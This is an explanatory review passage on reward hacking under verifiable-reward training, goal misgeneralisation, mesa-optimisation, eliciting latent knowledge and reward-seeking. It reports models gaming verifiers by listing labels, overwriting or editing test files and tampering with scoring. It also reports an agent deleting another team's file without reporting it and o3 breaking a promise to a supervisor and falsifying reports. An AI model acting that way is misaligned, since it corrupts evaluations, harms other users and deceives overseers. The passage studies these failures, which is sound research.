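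The trouble comes from copying long strings and from finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. For copying, Kraus and colleagues give every position a unique label, called a signpost. For finding the latest value, they record changes instead of values. Suppose a variable starts at 0 and the model writes "0 to 1" or "1 to 0" whenever it changes. The variable is now 1 if "0 to 1" appears more often than "1 to 0", so the model can find the value by counting, which attention does well, rather than by searching for the last change. Kraus and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn to carry out any computation at lengths beyond its training if the supply of signposts can grow with the problem.

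Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch. The models failed on longer problems even when they wrote out their steps, but the new formats improved their results. The formats also helped three existing language models, with 7, 24 and 70 billion parameters, without further training. In one test, these models had to work out the final value of a variable in code, and they did better when comments in the code recorded each change. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for current models.

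## Why do language models learn to satisfy the checker instead of doing the task?

Companies train language models to imitate text, but they now also have the models solve problems in mathematics, coding or logic, and reward the solutions that pass an automatic check. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the program that checks the solutions is the verifier. It may compare a final answer with a known one, run code against tests, or use another language model to judge the solution. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of what happens when the verifier makes mistakes.

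The model usually writes a group of answers to each problem, and the verifier gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. The popular training algorithm GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two answers out of eight pass, those two get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

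A wrong answer that the verifier passes earns the same reward as a correct one. Some verifiers pass wrong answers much more often than others. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of formatting or notation. Tests for code tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. In one audit, an automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. Some language models used as judges will approve an answer consisting of a single colon.

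### Rules and lists

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, give a clear example of accepted errors. In each of their problems, a model reads a description of several trains and their cars, with a label for each train, eastbound or westbound. It must then write a logical rule that explains the labels. In a tiny version, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A model could answer in either of these ways:

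- **Rule:** a train is eastbound if it has a red car.
- **List:** train0 is eastbound.

The verifier applies each answer to the trains in the problem and checks that every label is correct. Both answers pass, although the instructions require a rule that captures the pattern and the list, like the lookup table for stars and moons, contains no pattern. New examples would have exposed the list, but this verifier uses only the examples the model was given.

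Some of the lists looked like rules. In one problem, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars, and then named the individual cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may reward concealment, but this wording may also just be the easiest way to write a list as a rule.

They tell the two kinds of answer apart by renaming the objects. Train0 becomes t1, its car becomes c1, and so on, while the colours and labels stay the same. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train0 fails because no train has that name any more. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. The test is fair because renaming changes nothing that a proper rule could depend on. But it catches only shortcuts that use names, so a rule that fits these trains through a coincidence in their colours would still pass.

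Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 problems, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows how many problems the models solved with an answer that still worked after renaming, averaged over the four levels, and how many shortcuts they produced.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts, two easier levels | Shortcuts, third level | Shortcuts, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
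| GPT-5 | 82% | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 80% | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 68% | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 55% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 47% | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 39% | 3 | 3 | 7 |

As GPT-5-mini's effort (how much it reasons before it answers) increased, its total number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 84 (the separate counts for high effort add up to 83). Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use the extra reasoning to find ways round the verifier. However, GPT-5-mini also found real rules for about 250 more problems at high effort than at low effort, so most of the gain came from real solutions. The shortcuts came mainly on hard problems, and GPT-5, which solved the most problems, produced only four, so they look like a fallback for when the model can't find the rule.

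Helff and colleagues class eight models as trained without RLVR, and none of them produced a shortcut. Their classification of OpenAI's models is an assumption. The open OLMo models give better evidence because their developers publish the training methods. OLMo-3 produced no shortcuts, and OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR, produced 13.

The best evidence that the verifier causes the problem comes from a controlled experiment. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps on the train problems. They rewarded one copy with the original verifier and the other with the renaming test, and kept everything else the same. With the original verifier, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Then the original score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, leaving them about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming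 test as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

A flaw in the verifier was therefore enough to produce the shortcut. With further training, the true score stopped improving but didn't fall. The experiment used one run per verifier, and all the results come from a single benchmark. Helff and colleagues say they don't know how far the behaviour extends to other kinds of reasoning, such as mathematics.

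### When reward rises and correctness falls

In other cases the true score does fall. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the probability of a correct answer is

C = p(1 − q)

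Suppose training raises the share of answers the checker accepts from 50% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%. Correct answers then fall from 45% of the total (0.5 × 0.9) to 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The model has got worse, although the developers see its reward rise by 30 percentage points.

A rise in q, the share of errors, doesn't always reduce the share of correct answers. With acceptance at 80%, correct answers would have risen to 64% if q had risen only to 20%. They end below their starting level only if q ends above about 44%.

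For the general condition, we differentiate C with respect to training time:

dC/dt = (1 − q) dp/dt − p dq/dt

The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. The second is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are wrong. Correctness falls when

p dq/dt > (1 − q) dp/dt

For the number of correct accepted answers to fall, the correct share of accepted answers has to shrink by a larger factor than acceptance grows. In the example, acceptance grew by a factor of 1.6 and the correct share shrank by a factor of 1.8.

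Moya and colleagues prove that this inequality holds at some point if and only if training reaches a policy that earns more reward but is less correct than an earlier one. Under the definition from Skalse and colleagues, a reward is hackable if such a pair of policies exists, but here training also moves from one to the other. The proof assumes a fixed verifier and idealised training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps.

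### What makes the share of errors grow?

Moya and colleagues divide the possible answers into correct answers (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected answers (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that group more likely. Only accepted answers earn reward, so the reward gradient is a mixture of two of these directions:

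g = p[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H]

The ratio of accepted errors to correct answers grows if g points more towards errors than towards correct answers, which means that (s_H − s_G)·g is positive. Because the three probabilities always add up to 1, we can also write g as p(1 − p)[(s_G − s_N) + q(s_H − s_G)]. Putting this into the condition shows that the share of errors grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

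The second term, "hack bias", is never negative. Wrong answers that the checker accepts contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so the more of them a model produces, the more training reinforces them.

The first term is "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive if the changes that make correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones also make accepted errors more likely relative to correct answers. In a coding task, for example, learning to return output in the format the tests expect might boost programs that fake the result more than programs that calculate it. Leakage can also be negative, when learning to be correct makes accepted errors less likely relative to correct answers.

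These two terms can create a tipping point. If leakage is −0.2 and the squared distance ‖s_H − s_G‖² is 1, the share of errors shrinks when it is below 20% and grows when it is above. But the directions change during training, so the tipping point moves.

In Moya and colleagues' language model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell. They also prove that the verifier's records are not, in general, enough to detect the errors it accepted. But the condition depends on gradients that differ between models and tasks, so we can't use it to predict whether a particular system will hack its reward. The experiments on that question seem to contradict each other.

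### The case that RLVR only inherits errors

Some researchers think that RLVR mostly passes on errors the model already made. They can point to a standard result about training with a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The best policy is the original model with the probability of every accepted answer multiplied by the same factor, and all probabilities then rescaled to add up to 1.

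Suppose a model initially answers a problem correctly 30% of the time, makes an error that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and gives a rejected answer 60% of the time. If RLVR multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by 9, these rates become 64%, 21% and 14%. The accepted error is about twice as common as before, but it still makes up a quarter of accepted answers. On this account, RLVR makes rejected answers rarer without changing the proportions of correct answers and errors among the accepted ones.

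*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether this happens with ordinary coding tests. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version has about 105 per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, with five runs using the original tests as the reward and five using the extra tests. Before the main runs, Zhang registered the comparison and the threshold for a harmful difference, 1.5 percentage points.

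The weaker tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the stronger tests. But on held-out tasks, the model trained with the stronger tests was only 0.20 points better, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Both models improved on the original. The share of rewarded programs that were incorrect didn't grow during training or in a registered continuation to 800 steps.

Some of the extra tests were faulty, so a correct program could fail them. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and found that 47.6% were wrong. An earlier version of the audit, which allowed for fewer faults in the tests, had put this figure at 68.8%.

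The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and the original model was already writing similar ones. Zhang sampled the original model on 11 persistent errors and kept only the programs that passed the weak tests. For nine of the errors, the typical wrong output was at least as common as in the trained model. GRPO helps explain why training didn't favour these errors. When a group contains both correct programs and wrong ones that pass the tests, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so it doesn't push the model from one to the other. But in about 12% of the groups where any program passed, all the passing programs were wrong, so only wrong code was rewarded.

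This is good evidence that weak tests can be harmless. It covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. Two other models gave similar results for the training errors.

### Errors that work on many problems

The filter argument treats each problem separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied the consequences in a case small enough to calculate every probability exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply two numbers between 2 and 9, which makes 64 problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one particular wrong answer. They kept the number of accepted errors constant and varied how many problems shared the same error.

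Before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), errors made up about 13% of accepted answers. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and the model's true accuracy reached 97%. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, errors ended at 16% of accepted answers on average, and true accuracy ended at 84%. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed the difference, so the difference came from sharing parameters across problems.

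A simplified calculation shows why. Let V be the average reward. On a problem where the verifier accepts a certain wrong answer, that answer earns 1 − V more than average, and training makes it more likely. Elsewhere it earns V less than average, and training makes it less likely. If the verifier accepts it on a fraction u of the problems, and the model gives it equally often on all of them, the average push is

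u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training favours a wrong answer that passes on 60% of problems while the average reward is 40%, but works against it once the average reward exceeds 60%, so an error can grow early in training and disappear later. Li and colleagues warn that other effects are about as large, so comparing the pass rate with the average reward only suggests whether an error will grow or shrink.

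The results also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. At the low rate used for the figures above, ten runs with a universal wrong answer ended with error rates from 2% to 56%, and the median was slightly below the starting rate. At three times that learning rate, the error rate rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

When repairing a verifier, it matters which errors are removed. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that eliminated the same number of cases in which the verifier accepted a wrong answer. Accuracy was 98.7% after removing the wrong answer that passed on every problem, and 90.9% after removing wrong answers that each passed on only one. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points.

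Li and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagree. In Zhang's study, the errors that the checker accepted were specific to each task, so a model couldn't reuse them. In some other experiments, the model could pass every task by editing the file of tests. Listing labels also works on every one of the train problems. The explanation fits these cases, but nobody has tested it on the models in those studies. It also doesn't fully fit Zhang's results, because training the tiny network reduced errors that worked on only one problem, while in Zhang's study such errors mostly stayed level.

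### Random mistakes and reliable ones

Other researchers conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, and for random mistakes they are often right. If a verifier wrongly accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a fraction b of correct ones, the average difference in reward between a correct answer and a wrong one is

J = 1 − a − b

With a = 10% and b = 20%, J is 0.7. Correct answers still earn more, so training moves in the right direction but with a weaker signal. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions.

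A model can learn to cause a checker's mistakes only if they happen reliably rather than at random. In another experiment, a model trained with a verifier that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the verifier's error rate matters less than whether the model can find the errors and cause them at will.

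*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of different verifier mistakes. It uses computer security policies that allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features matter. This let the researchers measure the true quality of every explanation while they trained the model with a flawed verifier.

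One flawed verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but didn't penalize unnecessary ones. The model learned to cite nearly everything. If only three features matter and an explanation cites those three plus five others, this verifier gives it a perfect score. Its true score, which combines precision (3/8) with completeness (1), is 0.55. By the end of training, the verifier's score had reached 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

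The table's middle column shows how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations before training, counting ties as half. Where the last column has two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used for the reward | Preferred the worse explanation | True score after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses closely related features | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
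| Misreads 5% of features at random | 4% | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% at random | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% at random | 31% | 0.641 |
| Ignores superfluous features | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.714 |

Inaccurate scores do little harm if the verifier still ranks explanations correctly, because GRPO-style training depends mainly on comparing answers within a group. The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every answer the maximum score, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

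Arunkumar and colleagues distinguish verifiers that get hacked from noisy ones that merely dilute the signal. The noisier verifiers left the model about as bad as the hacked verifier, which ignored superfluous features, but their scores gave developers more warning. With heavy noise, the verifier's score ended below the true score, whereas the hacked verifier's score was near-perfect.

The researchers repeated the hacked case ten times with different software, models and settings. The model always ended up worse than with an exact reward, and clearly worse in seven cases. The gap was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. They tested several explanations for the smaller gap, but none accounted for it. One model showed hardly any damage until it got better initial training, which suggests that a model needs some competence before it can exploit a verifier.

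RLVR can also produce hacking that no one demonstrated to the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models could overwrite the program that tested their code. Two of eight models learned to do this through RLVR alone. Of six models first trained on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking, two began to hack within 100 steps. It is hard to say whether the first two models discovered something new or had always done it very rarely, but the difference may not matter much in practice, because a behaviour too rare to notice beforehand can become the usual one if it reliably earns reward.

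Most of this evidence comes from one family of models, Qwen. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a version of Qwen, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

### Right answers by wrong methods

Commercial models are much larger, and outsiders can't retrain them with a different verifier, but they can look for the behaviour in the finished models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for correct answers reached by guessing, searching or recalling a formula when the problem called for a derivation.

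Among answers that an ordinary benchmark would mark correct, the share reached through such shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference. It was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Across all answers, right or wrong, shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level, and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts.

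People can disagree about what counts as a wrong method. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until their product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended reasoning. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so a match proves the answer is right.

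The measurements are uncertain too. A panel of language models judged the solutions. When the researchers checked it against human experts, it missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel made more misses than false alarms in that sample. At those error rates, however, it would overcount shortcuts wherever their true share was below about 30%. The false-alarm rate can't have been constant, since the panel flagged so few easy solutions, but the figures for the better models could still be either too high or too low.

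A further experiment gives firmer evidence that shortcuts inflate scores. Telling three strong models to avoid shortcuts, and allowing them to give up, lowered their accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3% under the strictest instructions. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from correct answers that the models hadn't properly derived.

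None of this shows that RLVR caused the shortcuts. Weaker models took them more often when they couldn't solve a problem properly, as GPT-5-nano did with the trains. A model may guess because it can't find the real solution.

### How often do current agents cheat?

Agents that use software tools have more ways to satisfy a checker, such as changing the checker itself. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

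Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates in the same test ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) adds rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

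Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

These results show that modern training doesn't inevitably produce frequent cheating. Cheating rates vary enormously, even between two models from Google. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reached a similar view after finding cheating in all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, the rates ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs, and the institute thinks these rates depend heavily on how developers train a model as well as on how capable it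 is. We can't conclude that OpenAI's models improved from 14.1% to 0.8%, because the two organisations used different tests.

A low average can also hide a serious weakness. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average cheating rate of 0.8%. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games and found large differences between kinds of cheating. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden file containing the solution, but it exploited bugs in the game's code in 28% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the file in 1.8% of trials and exploited bugs in 36%. Most models also cheated more as the games got harder, so a low rate on tasks that a model finds easy is weak evidence of a low rate on tasks at the limit of its ability.

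Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about higher-stakes situations. That seems reasonable, but a model that behaves well on small tasks may still cheat on larger ones.

Measured rates also depend on detection. AISI used a language model to read the records of each run and treats its figures as lower bounds, because this monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, says its counts show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

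A more basic limitation is that these tests measure only misconduct. Zhang's models wrote programs that passed three tests and failed others, with no sign of tampering. A cheating test wouldn't count any of these programs, so an agent could have a cheating rate of zero and still produce many wrong solutions that the grader accepts. We also can't tell from a low rate whether a model is trying to do the task or trying to get the grader's approval, if the grader in the test is good enough that both lead to the same behavior.

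## Can a correct training signal still produce the wrong goal?

A verifier that never accepted a wrong answer would remove the errors that language models learn to exploit. But a model trained with it could still learn the wrong goal, because an unintended goal may earn the same rewards in training as the intended one. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system competently pursues the unintended goal in new conditions.

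### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The points therefore rewarded exactly what the designers wanted, unlike in CoastRunners, where they rewarded the wrong thing.

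The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then tested them on levels with the coin placed randomly. The agents still navigated the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. In training, going right had always led to the coin, so the reward had not favoured going to the coin over going right.

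The coin did have some influence. An agent that can't see the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers worked out how often such an agent would miss it. The trained agents missed it less often than that.

When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, far fewer agents ran past it in the test, and higher percentages helped more. Theories of shortcut learning predict this, since a few exceptions are enough to create some pressure towards the intended rule.

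But exceptions don't always work so quickly. In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. Agents that trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents that trained with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner still relied on location unless the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese.

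### Which wrong goal did the agents learn?

The CoinRun agents might have learned to go to the end wall rather than to go right, since the coin was always beside that wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it carried on through.

The training algorithm also used a second network, called the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Training uses these estimates to adjust the policy. The critic's estimates were highest at positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So a correct reward produced two different wrong goals in the same system, reaching the wall for the critic and moving right for the policy.

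In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake if the designers cared about shape, but not if they cared about colour. The training rewards were all correct, and they were consistent with both goals.

### Losing the skill or keeping it for the wrong goal

An agent can also fail in new conditions because it can no longer do the task. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this from pursuing the wrong goal. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning makes it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it achieves that goal well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with a different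 one.

In their main example, an agent in a simulated landscape must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. The agent gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed this bot around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck near the edge of the map. This did less damage, because doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 in this game, while following the wrong bot led to a large negative score.

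Langosco and colleagues offer a more mathematical way to tell the two failures apart. They compare how probable an agent's path is if it was heading for one of the possible goals with how probable it is if a simple reflex produced each move. On a small grid, this gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. However, they had scripted both paths, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in practice people judge by watching what the agent does.

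### Proxy alignment

Neither definition requires the system to contain anything like a goal, but an earlier theory does. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through options, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything.

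Gradient descent is an optimiser, and it might produce a network that is also an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. They call the objective used in training the base objective, and the objective the network uses in its own search the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that led to good scores, and nobody writes it down.

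Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red and nothing else is. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. If the doors later turn blue and other objects are red, an agent with the second objective will navigate skillfully to the wrong objects. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent pseudo-aligned if its own objective (the mesa-objective) agrees with the objective used to train it (the base objective) on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The maze agent shows one form of this, proxy alignment, in which the mesa-objective is a proxy for the base objective.

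A designer therefore has two separate problems. The base objective may differ from what the designer wants (the outer alignment problem), and the mesa-objective may differ from the base objective (the inner alignment problem). Improving the reward or the verifier addresses only the outer problem.

A stand-in can also be easier to learn because it comes up more often than the reward does. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests, each of which used up a key. Only opening a chest earned reward, but there were twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys helped it earn more. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although it could use only half the keys. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the picture of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

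Langosco and colleagues point out that these experiments don't show that the agents were mesa-optimisers. The CoinRun policy may be just a set of reflexes for moving right and getting past obstacles. The failure could go further in a mesa-optimiser, because a system that searches for ways to achieve a wrong objective might find some that never came up in training.

### Two reporters

Anyone watching CoinRun can see the agent run past the coin. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a case in which people can't see the failure.

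Suppose an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. Its predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People approve plans whose predicted video looks good. But a plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. If the predictor correctly predicts that video by modeling what the thief will do, it must contain information about the theft.

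To extract this information, the designers add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to know the right answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the plan and the video, and gives that as its answer.

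| Situation | Could be in the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Someone steals it in full view | yes | "No" | "No" |
| Someone steals it and fools the camera undetectably | no | "No" | "Yes" |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it repeats their mistakes.

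The human simulator may also be easier to learn. It has to contain a model of human reasoning, which is complicated but doesn't grow with the predictor. The direct translator has to connect human ideas to the predictor's internal workings, which may become more complicated and less like human thought as the predictor grows. Suppose a model of human reasoning takes a million bits to describe, and translation takes one bit for every 100 components of the predictor. Human simulation is then simpler than translation for any predictor with more than 100 million components, so a penalty on complexity would favour the wrong reporter for larger, more powerful predictors.

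A more promising remedy is to penalise computation. The predictor has already computed what happens to the diamond, so a direct translator might only need to look up the result, whereas a human simulator has to infer it from the video. The counterexample is a training set in which that inference is fairly easy. Simulating a person then takes a fixed amount of computation, while finding the answer inside the predictor may take more and more as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues think this counterexample leaves more hope than the earlier ones, because harder training questions might give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

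*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* gives another reason not to rely on penalising computation. If a system faces enough different tasks, the fastest way to handle them may be to learn a solution to each one as it arises. The penalty would then favour a fast learning procedure, but the solutions it found could still have the wrong goals. One reader objected that building good solutions in directly would be faster than learning them, which, if true, would defeat the argument.

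In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better remedies and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describe a counterexample to each of the main approaches. The approach with the most prizewinners was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with another task, since true answers should be useful. But a reporter could encode useful information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

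This is all a thought experiment. Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy as soon as they can imagine one plausible system in which it would fail. For simplicity, they also assume that both people and the predictor reason with networks of probabilities. Their counterexamples show that no remedy so far is guaranteed to work, but they don't establish which reporter gradient descent would usually find.

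### Models that seek reward

A language model might similarly learn to produce whatever its grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

Reward-seeking is harder to correct than the CoinRun agents' habit of going right. Moving the coin in a few levels makes that habit lose reward. But adding new examples to a language model's training doesn't penalize reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards on each example will still earn full reward.

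Some models explicitly mention their graders. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but stray data indicated that a grader would reward an even one, and the model chose to ignore the user. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two saved versions of OpenAI's o3 mentioned the grader in about 30% of their reasoning and tailored their final action to it in about 40% of cases. But a model can act on a guess about the grader without mentioning it, and it may behave differently if it recognises a test.

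Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models took to be true. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure of reward-seeking is

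gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference. The documents also need to include an opposing preference because in early trials, when they included only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it.

The researchers applied this to four saved versions from a capabilities-focused training run for o3 that included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader against each of the others grew during training, while its preferences among the other three changed little.

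They then tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, respectively. A second test, which involved falsifying reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

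The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they taught the model to lie. The 9% is more revealing, because the model became honest when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, even though in those documents OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

The gaps between the other parties hardly grew, though they should have grown too if later versions were simply absorbing the documents better. The method is not fully reliable, however. Højmark and colleagues tried it on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The evidence of a trend also comes from a single training run and was mixed on two of the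 four main coding tests.

Learning to cheat seems to strengthen reward-seeking. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

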